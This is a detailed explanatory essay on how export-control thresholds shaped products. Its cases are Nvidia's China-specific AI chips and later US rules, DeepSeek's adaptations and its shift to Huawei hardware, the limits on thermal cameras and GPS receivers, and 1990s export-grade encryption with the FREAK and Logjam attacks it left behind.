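The H20 falls short of branch b.1 by 1.3 per cent and of branch b.2 by about 9 per cent. It is also close to the best chip that the test leaves uncontrolled. To stay uncontrolled, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need a density below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Standard manufacturing equipment cannot print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a single-die chip has to stay below 2,400. It needs a die of about 750 square millimetres or more to come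 close to that figure with a density under 3.2, and Nvidia already had a die that large in the H100. Joining two of the largest possible dies would raise the permitted TPP by only about 14 per cent.

Two smaller Nvidia chips from the same period fall just under other limits in the test. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 limit. The L2 exceeds that limit with a density of about 5.2, but its TPP of about 1,540 is just below the level at which the density limit applies. Three chips just under three different limits are strong evidence that Nvidia designed to the rule.

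Nvidia could have tried to sell China a more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security created an exception that let companies ship data-centre chips in the b branches to China if they notified the government and it did not object within 25 days. The H20 needed no notification, and a maker that has to commit to production long before it sells anything has good reason to avoid a procedure that could end in refusal.

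Nvidia made the same choice with a gaming card. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, scored about 5,285. Nvidia could have used the notification procedure to sell it in China, but instead released the RTX 4090 D there, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700.

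Some companies may have withheld products the rules did not cover. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the Bureau that small firms, and even large multinationals unfamiliar with the details, would "over-comply" by restricting legitimate trade. The Bureau denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it simplified the calculation.

### Why the H20 kept its fast memory

The H20 computes at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350). Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test counted memory bandwidth, and the 2022 rule explicitly excluded data passing to and from working memory from the interconnect figure. The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect condition, so Nvidia could also restore the full 900 GB/s links between chips.

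Fast memory matters most for running a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and stores each in one byte. With a single user, the H20 needs 70 ÷ 4,000 seconds, or 17.5 milliseconds, to read them. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, which the chip finishes in less than half a millisecond. The H20's calculating circuits are idle most of the time, so having fewer of them barely slows it down. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the same parameters, so the H20, the chip for China, is faster at this job.

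The H20's advantage disappears as more people use the chip at once, because the chip can read the model's parameters once for all of them but has to do more arithmetic for each additional user. On the same assumptions, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. These figures leave out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read, and including it would favour the H20. A company serving large numbers of people would still prefer the H100, though the H20 is good for fast answers or long conversations.

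In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic takes up most of the time, and it takes nearly seven H20s to do the work of one H100. A buyer with enough money, space and electricity could still assemble that many, and the fast links would help them work together.

The 2023 rule therefore reduced what Nvidia could sell for training far more than the 2022 rule had, but it did much less to limit running models. This gap became more important as developers began to train models by having them write many attempts at a problem and reinforcing the successful ones, which made generating text a growing part of training. It also became more important because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

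In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that give the H20 its speed. The control covers memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package, but exempts memory packaged with a processor if the combined product mainly does processing. Chinese data centres could therefore still buy H20s with the stacks attached, although Chinese chip designers could not freely buy the stacks for their own processors.

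### Other designers and the foundry limits

Chinese companies that design their own chips can also design them to fall just under the limits, or tell the foundry that they have. In January 2025 the Bureau instructed foundries to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if a designer that meets the government's conditions states the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, the foundry can rely on a transistor count that it or an approved packaging company has confirmed for the finished package.

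The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Foundries estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. If a process can fit 100 million per square millimetre, any die under 300 square millimetres passes. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that this estimate may be well above the true number, and lets foundries use design software to settle close cases.

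### From the H20 licence to the January 2026 rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published test ignored these features. The H20 still passed that test, but Nvidia could no longer rely on the result to export the chip without a licence. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion because it had built up stock and ordered parts for a chip with few buyers outside China.

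In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. By then, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Later that year President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the change to a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

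The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January 2026. A chip above the 2023 thresholds still needs a licence for China. Officials previously presumed they would refuse the application, but they now judge it case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

The new ceiling is almost nine times the 2,400 threshold that the H20 was built to stay under. The government appears to have set it to fit existing products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a per cent under the limit.

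The rule now covers memory bandwidth, and its definitions make that bandwidth hard to hide. The memory total must include any traffic between the processor and its memory, wherever the memory is located, that the maker does not report as interconnect bandwidth. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but the applicant must report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the chip's peak power consumption.

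An independent laboratory must also confirm the specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample if it chooses the sample itself. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the application. The Bureau can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time. Under the earlier rules, TPP came from the highest figure in the maker's brochure. Testing makes it much harder to sell a chip that exceeds the limit but is advertised as being under it, though a sample could miss a few altered chips in a large batch.

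The testing requirement also affects the chips' route to China. Foundries in Taiwan make most of them, but the case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so the chips have to go there first. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that this route allowed the US government to collect a 25 per cent tariff.

### Why the 2026 rule discourages chips made only for China

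The summary of the January 2026 rule limits the new policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The detailed conditions tie exports to American sales through a quota. For each product, the total TPP that a company ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product that it has shipped to customers for use in the United States:

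TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for US use

A company that has sold 100,000 units of a chip in the United States can thus export up to 50,000. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its quota is zero. The maker could try to sell the weakened chip in the United States, but few American customers would want an H20 when they could buy an H200. The company must also explain any change to the model's specifications since launch, which makes it difficult to export an altered chip under the name of one that sells well at home.

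Another condition requires the company to certify that its exports will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The company would have trouble certifying this for a China-only design, because the foundry could have used the same wafers for other chips.

These conditions remove the incentive that the 2022 and 2023 tests gave makers to find a specification officials had not counted. Under the 2026 policy, a maker gains nothing by tailoring a chip, because only a product good enough for the American market earns a quota. But the policy also allows a much more powerful chip to be exported. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's calculating speed and more memory bandwidth, and critics of the policy wanted China to have neither chip.

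The quota applies only to chips that need a licence under the 2023 thresholds. A maker can still design a weaker chip for China that stays under those thresholds, without having to sell any in the United States. That investment is risky because the US government can require a licence for a particular chip after the maker has built it, as it did with the H20.

### The position in late 2026

Sales under the new policy started slowly. The United States cleared H200 supplies to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and some other Chinese companies in May 2026, but shipments had only recently begun by August, according to the Korean journalist 황 (2026) in *엔비디아, 中 전용 LPU 출시설 부인⋯"로드맵에 없다"*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from the Hopper family, which includes the H200.

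On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them. Reuters reports that Nvidia had left these sales out of its forecast and that Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

Weak demand is one plausible reason. Technopolis News reports that China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. Huang had said in May that Nvidia had largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei. Politics in Washington may also have contributed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is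 suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The government had also just issued a rule on renting chips abroad, and Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the day Kress spoke. If China's refusals were the main cause, changing the chip would not have saved the sales.

Nvidia may have considered another chip for China. In August 2026, Liu reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, citing two employees, that the company would begin shipping one in small batches by the end of the year and that several customers had placed orders. 황's account of the report describes the chip as a language processing unit (LPU), which works alongside Nvidia's main chips to make a finished model answer faster. It uses technology licensed from the start-up Groq, and Nvidia had reportedly adjusted the hardware and software to comply with US export rules.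 Like the H20, such a chip would be useful mainly for running models.

Nvidia called the report incorrect. AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no LPU sales in China, and adds that it had no China-specific version on its roadmap. The denial is broad but would not rule out selling the standard LPU there later.

### Thermal cameras and satellite navigation

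Other export limits have produced more stable designs. Thermal cameras, which form pictures from heat, can help soldiers aim or drive in the dark. US rules are much looser for many models that produce no more than nine frames per second, so manufacturers sell 9-hertz versions for export alongside versions that run at 30 or 60. FLIR's Lepton, a thermal sensor small enough for a phone, delivers about 8.7 frames per second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 1.5 metres between frames at 9 hertz and less than half a metre at 30. The slower camera is therefore poor at following moving targets, but it works almost as well for an electrician looking for an overheated fuse.

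Frame rate is a better proxy than chip speed in two respects. Many slow chips can together do the work of a much faster one, but slow cameras owned by different buyers do not help anyone aim. The government has also had less reason to revise the frame-rate limit than the chip limit, because the speed of a car or a soldier does not double every few years.

Satellite-navigation receivers have a similar limit because a missile could use one to steer. Under an old export standard, many civilian receivers stop reporting their position above about 515 metres per second (1,000 knots) or an altitude of 18,000 metres. Current US controls on receivers for aircraft set a speed threshold of 600 metres per second and no altitude threshold, but some makers have kept the altitude limit.

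The wording of the old standard was ambiguous. Some makers shut the receiver down only when it passes both the speed and altitude limits, which affects missiles and rockets but hardly anything else. Others shut it down when it passes either one. A weather balloon moves slowly but rises to 30,000 metres, so the stricter kind of receiver stops working partway through the flight. Balloonists have learned to check which models keep working. The cut-off is usually a few lines of software, and anyone who can write a receiver program for a general-purpose radio can leave it out.

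## How developers in China adapted to restricted chips

Customers who bought Nvidia's weakened chips had to do part of the engineering needed to work around their limits. Some developers in China wrote software that reduced the effect of the H800's slower links between chips. Others used chips made in China or rented restricted chips in other countries.

### Training on the H800

The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which publishes detailed accounts of its methods. It trained its DeepSeek-V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Each machine held eight of these chips, connected by links. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that each chip's link runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900 "for regulatory compliance". The 400 GB/s counts traffic in both directions, so the link carries 200 GB/s each way, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. The network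 between machines carries 50 GB/s per chip.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces computation. However, a token's experts usually sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

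DeepSeek's engineers limited the traffic between chips by training without tensor parallelism, which splits each large multiplication among several chips. The chips must then combine their partial results in every layer of the model, and a slow link makes them wait each time. DeepSeek instead gave each group of chips a different set of layers (pipeline parallelism) and spread the experts across machines (expert parallelism).

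The engineers also overlapped computation with communication. Their scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two batches of work so that the chips compute on one while transferring data for the other. If computation and communication take equally long, doing them in turn leaves the calculating circuits idle half the time, so a perfect overlap would nearly double the speed. DualPipe needs more memory, however, because it keeps two copies of the model's parameters.

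Moving the data takes processing power too. DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, to communication. These units forwarded data between the network and the links, added up results from different experts and converted numbers between formats. Zhao and colleagues asked chipmakers to build a separate processor for this work.

### Sending each token to fewer machines

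DeepSeek also changed the model itself to reduce traffic, using a method it calls node-limited routing (a node is one machine). In Zhao and colleagues' example, 256 experts are spread over 8 machines, 32 on each, and the router picks 8 experts for every token. If sending a token over the network to one machine takes time *t*, sending it to 8 experts on 8 different machines takes 8*t*.

If several of the experts share a machine, the sender can transmit the token there once, and the receiving chip passes copies to its neighbours over the faster links. The network time therefore depends on the number of machines, *M*, and not on the number of experts:

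network time = *M* × *t*

DeepSeek capped *M* at 4, so a token costs at most 4*t*.

To apply the cap, the router first scores every expert for the token. It then adds up the two highest scores on each machine (8 experts divided by 4 machines), keeps the four machines with the highest totals and chooses the best 8 of their 128 experts. This reduces traffic but can exclude high-scoring experts on other machines.

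The cap halves network time only in the worst case, when a token's 8 experts would otherwise be on 8 different machines. If the router chose experts at random, they would be on about 5.3 machines on average, and a cap of 4 would save about a quarter of the network time. Real routers do not, so the actual saving depends on how the model has learned to group its experts.

### Which changes the restriction caused

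DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism in training has the clearest connection to the export rule, because Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the H800's limited link. But the technical report describes the technique as "costly" in any case and credits memory savings with making it unnecessary, so DeepSeek might have used little of it on H100s as well. DeepSeek still uses tensor parallelism in some cases to shorten response times when it runs the finished model.

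Node-limited routing is harder to attribute to the rule. It saves traffic on the network between machines, which the rule did not slow down, since H100 servers commonly use the same 50 GB/s network cards. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the H800's links could have passed each token to an average of 3.2 experts per machine without delay. DeepSeek needed only 2, so even the slower links had spare capacity at this step. On an H100, the links would have been about nine times as fast as the network instead of four, making it even more attractive to send a token to each machine once and forward it locally.

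DeepSeek's next major model gives a rough idea of which changes were worth keeping. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the cap on the number of machines but kept and refined the overlap. The new version divides the experts into waves, so the chips can compute on one wave while data for the next arrives. Models using it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the technique, and up to 1.96 times as fast on work where delays matter most. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

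The company also worked out how much bandwidth the overlap needs. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, communication disappears behind computation if:

*C* ÷ *B* ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

*C* is the chip's peak computing speed and *B* is its interconnect bandwidth. Each GB/s is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. The 160 GB/s that DeepSeek got from the H800's link would be enough for about 980 trillion, roughly half the chip's peak at 8 bits. Beyond the threshold, extra bandwidth helps little, and DeepSeek advised chipmakers against adding it without limit. Overlap thus helps on any chip whose work involves a lot of communication, especially if its link is slow.

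Training with 8-bit arithmetic would have been worthwhile even without the restriction. Nvidia had not slowed the H800's 8-bit calculations, which in theory run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, as they do on an H100. In DeepSeek's trials, the model's training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit version's. The chip added up 8-bit products too coarsely, producing errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test, so the engineers copied the partial sums to more precise circuits at regular intervals. This weakness came from Nvidia's design for that generation of chips, not from export rules. The slow link did give DeepSeek another reason to use 8-bit numbers, because they halve the data that chips send to the experts.

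DeepSeek's method of compressing the stored record of a conversation would also appeal to any company that pays for memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token for this record, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Software can make better use of restricted chips but cannot increase their supply. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Switching is laborious because developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users. The Ascend version of vLLM is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original and offers only some of its features.

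DeepSeek did much of this conversion work in 2026. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several software libraries. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei gets a leading AI laboratory, which it lacks, to prove its chips, and DeepSeek gets computing power it cannot otherwise buy. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, and possibly by 2027.

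By December DeepSeek was serving its V4.1 Flash model to customers on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then each received about 138 tokens per second. This is fast for requests averaging 98,000 tokens, although DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that input.

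*DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports that the Ascend 950DT ran at 94 per cent of an unnamed rival chip's speed when few people were using it. Under load, its total output was much lower, at 33 per cent of the rival's for reading prompts and 42 per cent for writing answers. An operator would have to buy and power about three Ascends to match one rival chip at reading prompts, and about 2.4 at writing answers, though an individual user might not notice any difference.

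There is less evidence about training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend hardware. Post-training, which follows a model's main training run, can be a small part of the total training. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours.

Huawei also has trouble making enough good chips. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei therefore sells the Ascend 950 in many variants, pairing weaker memory with weaker processors. Huawei has enough demand for its chips. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) cites a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 Ascend chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia.

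### Renting restricted chips abroad

Developers in China who could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could also rent time on them in other countries over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

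For years, US export law allowed developers in China to use restricted chips remotely. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The chip rules limited where hardware could go, and the hardware stayed outside China.

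ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power that China reaches through foreign clouds in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, nearly 500 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it was made in October, before the US government acted.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. The Bureau will judge applications case by case. The rule does not ban renting computing power as such.

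Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 758 H100s. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had a TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds up the chips in data centres that work as a unified whole.

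A customer could still rent a smaller number of chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it could work for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

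The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An owner who starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original export. Data centres already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is less effective against operators that already have all the Nvidia chips they need. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals open to challenge.

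Commercial recommender systems, which select what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt. The same chips can run these systems or train a language model, so a data centre operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

To address diversion, the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company or its subsidiary. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways foundries could accept designs from companies in restricted countries, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have substitutes for Nvidia's chips made abroad.

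SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in the rule's first weeks. Delayed orders may come back once operators get licences, so the figure indicates early disruption more than lost capacity.

### Whether the controls backfired

Critics of the chip controls argue that the restrictions led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and gave Huawei a protected market. DeepSeek is the usual example of this efficiency. In the company's own tests, its V3 model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of 2024. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. With a million tokens of input, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for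 its stored record of earlier tokens. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be three to six months behind that of the best American models.

Huawei has gained customers too. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences are available and that China plans to invest $532 billion in computing capacity over five years. Michael Parekh (2026) writes in his newsletter, *AI*, that Huawei is at the centre of what remains of China's AI supply after the latest US measures.

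Figures on total capacity support the opposite view. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. They think export controls will keep it from catching up by 2030. Epoch AI also used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

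DeepSeek's engineers say the network they designed for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over 2,000. They also calculated how fast a model like V3 could answer a user if communication were the only limit. With the model's experts spread over DeepSeek's 50 GB/s network, the maximum was 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 GB/s and is too powerful to qualify under the January 2026 export policy, it was about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, but the difference between them is far larger than the gains DeepSeek has reported from overlapping.

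Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. Efficient methods get more out of each chip, while the controls reduce how many good chips a Chinese developer can get. DeepSeek also publishes its methods and much of its code, so American developers can use them on far larger clusters. So the improvements help DeepSeek produce good models but don't necessarily narrow the gap in total computing capacity.

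It is also uncertain how much of the efficiency the controls caused. DeepSeek had reasons to save money on any chip, and several of its most important techniques had little to do with the slow link. The case that the controls helped Huawei is stronger, because companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had an obvious reason to pay to switch. But the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry regardless of the controls, and its pressure on buyers also helped Huawei.

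The limits on chip sales increased demand for Huawei's products, while separate US controls on manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory restrict how many it can make. If Huawei could expand production freely, the sales limits would look much more like a mistake. Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions, about five times the power Horinger can supply to computing equipment.

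## Encryption weakened for export and the flaws it left

The US government set a numerical export limit on encryption long before it set one on AI chips. In the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally had to weaken it for customers abroad. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many products kept the weakened modes. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use those modes against people in any country, including the United States.

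### What each extra bit of a key adds

An encryption program scrambles data with a key, a number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. An attacker who finds no flaw in the method can still try every possible key, which is called exhaustive search. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so adding one bit doubles the number of keys and the time needed to search them.

Going from 40 bits to 128 means 88 doublings, which makes the search about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. For an attacker who can test a billion keys per second, the times are:

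| Key length (bits) | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

On average, the attacker finds the key about halfway through the search. Computers of the 1990s were far slower than this, but 40-bit keys were already too short. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, broke a 40-bit web session in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

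RSA, a widely used public-key system, lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. RSA keys are much longer than ordinary keys because an attacker can break one by factoring a single large number, which is much faster than trying every possible key. A 512-bit RSA key is therefore far weaker than an ordinary 128-bit key.

### Domestic and international editions

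The US government controlled encryption as a munition and generally prohibited companies from exporting software with keys longer than 40 bits. Exported versions of SSL, the protocol that first protected web connections, could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits, according to DigiCert's *FREAK*.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, responded with two editions. The domestic one used 128-bit keys and the international one 40-bit keys. To download the domestic edition, users had to show that they were in the United States or Canada. Many Americans took the international edition to save trouble, which left them with weak encryption that the export rule did not require them to have.

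Lotus Notes, an email and document system for businesses, also came in two editions. In *Re: Lotus Notes*, Kaufman (1996) posted the company's explanation of an unusual compromise in the new international edition. Each message had a 64-bit key, but Notes encrypted 24 of those bits with an RSA key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. The government could recover the 24 bits with its private key and then search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64 bits, which meant 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys.

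Lotus also had to stop customers from deleting the attached field. The recipient's copy of Notes could not decrypt the field, but by then it had the message key and the government's public key, so it could recreate the field and compare the two versions. If they differed, it refused to open the message. A customer who wanted to keep the government from using the field would have had to alter the software at both ends.

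The field also needed random padding, which Notes had to send encrypted. An eavesdropper who knew the padding could have guessed the 24 bits in at most 17 million attempts, and would then have faced the same 40-bit search as the government. Even with the padding hidden, the scheme depended on the government keeping one private key secret, because anyone who stole it could have reduced every international customer's protection to 40 bits.

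This protected customers abroad better than a plain 40-bit key against everyone except the US government. Two years later Kaufman (1998), who worked at Iris, which developed Notes for Lotus, called the arrangement a backdoor. He described eavesdropping as "somewhere between easy and trivial" for the US government.

The two editions also had to exchange messages, so they used the largest key size both supported. An American company with the domestic edition therefore got weaker protection whenever it wrote to an office abroad. HCL Software's *The evolution of Notes RSA key sizes* explains that each user's identity file contained two pairs of RSA keys, one for domestic and one for international use. Signatures could use the stronger pair because the rules mainly covered secrecy. Lotus said this design came "at no small cost" and that it still opposed the regulations.

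### The case for the controls and the evidence of delay

American intelligence agencies rely heavily on intercepting foreign communications, and officials feared that strong encryption in mass-market software would make those communications unreadable. Export limits were meant to protect that access without weakening encryption for Americans, but they also had to leave foreign customers some protection. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), officials considered methods such as 512-bit RSA strong enough for everyday use, though the US government could break them.

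This argument assumed that the government would stay well ahead of other attackers. In 1996, Lotus was already warning that a growing number of those attackers could search 40-bit keys. A key of fixed length becomes easier to break every year as computers improve, for other attackers as well as for the government.

The best evidence that the controls delayed encryption comes from Lotus, which opposed them and so had little reason to exaggerate their success. In its 1996 explanation, Lotus conceded that the controls had succeeded by one important measure, since "no mass-deployed worldwide cryptography has emerged" and most communications were still unencrypted. But it offered no measurements, and the web was only a few years old. Slow computers and customers' lack of interest could also explain much of the delay.

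Despite the controls, people abroad could get strong encryption if they looked for it. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote SSLeay, a free implementation of SSL that later became OpenSSL, which many of the world's web servers use. Another Australian program, Fortify, altered Netscape's international browser to use 128-bit keys. However, users had to know about Fortify and install it, and most people keep their software's default settings.

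The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users more than for governments or well-organised criminals. The delay could still have helped an intelligence agency, because ordinary users account for most traffic and many people of interest are careless. It also left ordinary users exposed to thieves. Lotus made this point in 1996, citing attacks on banks and industrial control systems as reasons for better encryption everywhere.

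### Why the weak modes outlived the rules

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. An American shop that wanted foreign customers needed a server that accepted the export methods, because the international browsers had nothing stronger. American browsers also had to support those methods to reach foreign servers that offered nothing else. Even software written outside the United States, such as OpenSSL, included them for compatibility.

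The weakened products outlasted the law. By 2000 browsers could use stronger encryption worldwide, and the next version of TLS, the successor to SSL, deprecated the export methods. But programmers left the code for these methods in their libraries, and many server operators never switched them off.

Removing the old methods seemed to offer little benefit. As Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017), the negotiation should always select the strongest method both sides support. A server that still accepts export keys should therefore not harm a modern browser that refuses them. An operator who disabled them risked losing a few customers with old software and expected no security gain for anyone else.

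### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015 Beurdouche and colleagues showed that this reasoning was wrong. While testing how TLS programs respond to out-of-order messages, they found that several would accept an export-grade RSA key without having asked for it. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could use this flaw to force the connection onto a weak key, break the key, and read or alter the traffic. The researchers called the attack FREAK, for factoring RSA export keys.

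The error was in OpenSSL and in Apple's and Microsoft's own TLS software, so it affected most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop ones. For the attack to work, the server also had to accept export keys. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports daily scans of the public internet, which found these shares of servers accepting them:

| Servers | 3 March 2015 | Later scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
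| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| HTTPS servers at the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

HTTPS encrypts web traffic. The scans measured exposure, not attacks, and a visitor with a safe browser faced no risk from FREAK on any of these servers. LWN reported that the affected sites included that of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications.

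Export keys had become cheap to break. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and by 2015 Beurdouche and colleagues could do it within hours on rented cloud computers. Feisty Duck put the cost at as little as $100. Many servers also kept the same export key for days, so an attacker could use one broken key against many visitors.

Researchers announced Logjam two months later. It affected Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel. Unlike the earlier flaw, it came from the TLS protocol itself, which gave a browser no reliable way to tell that the server had sent an export-grade key. A browser could therefore follow the standard and still be vulnerable.

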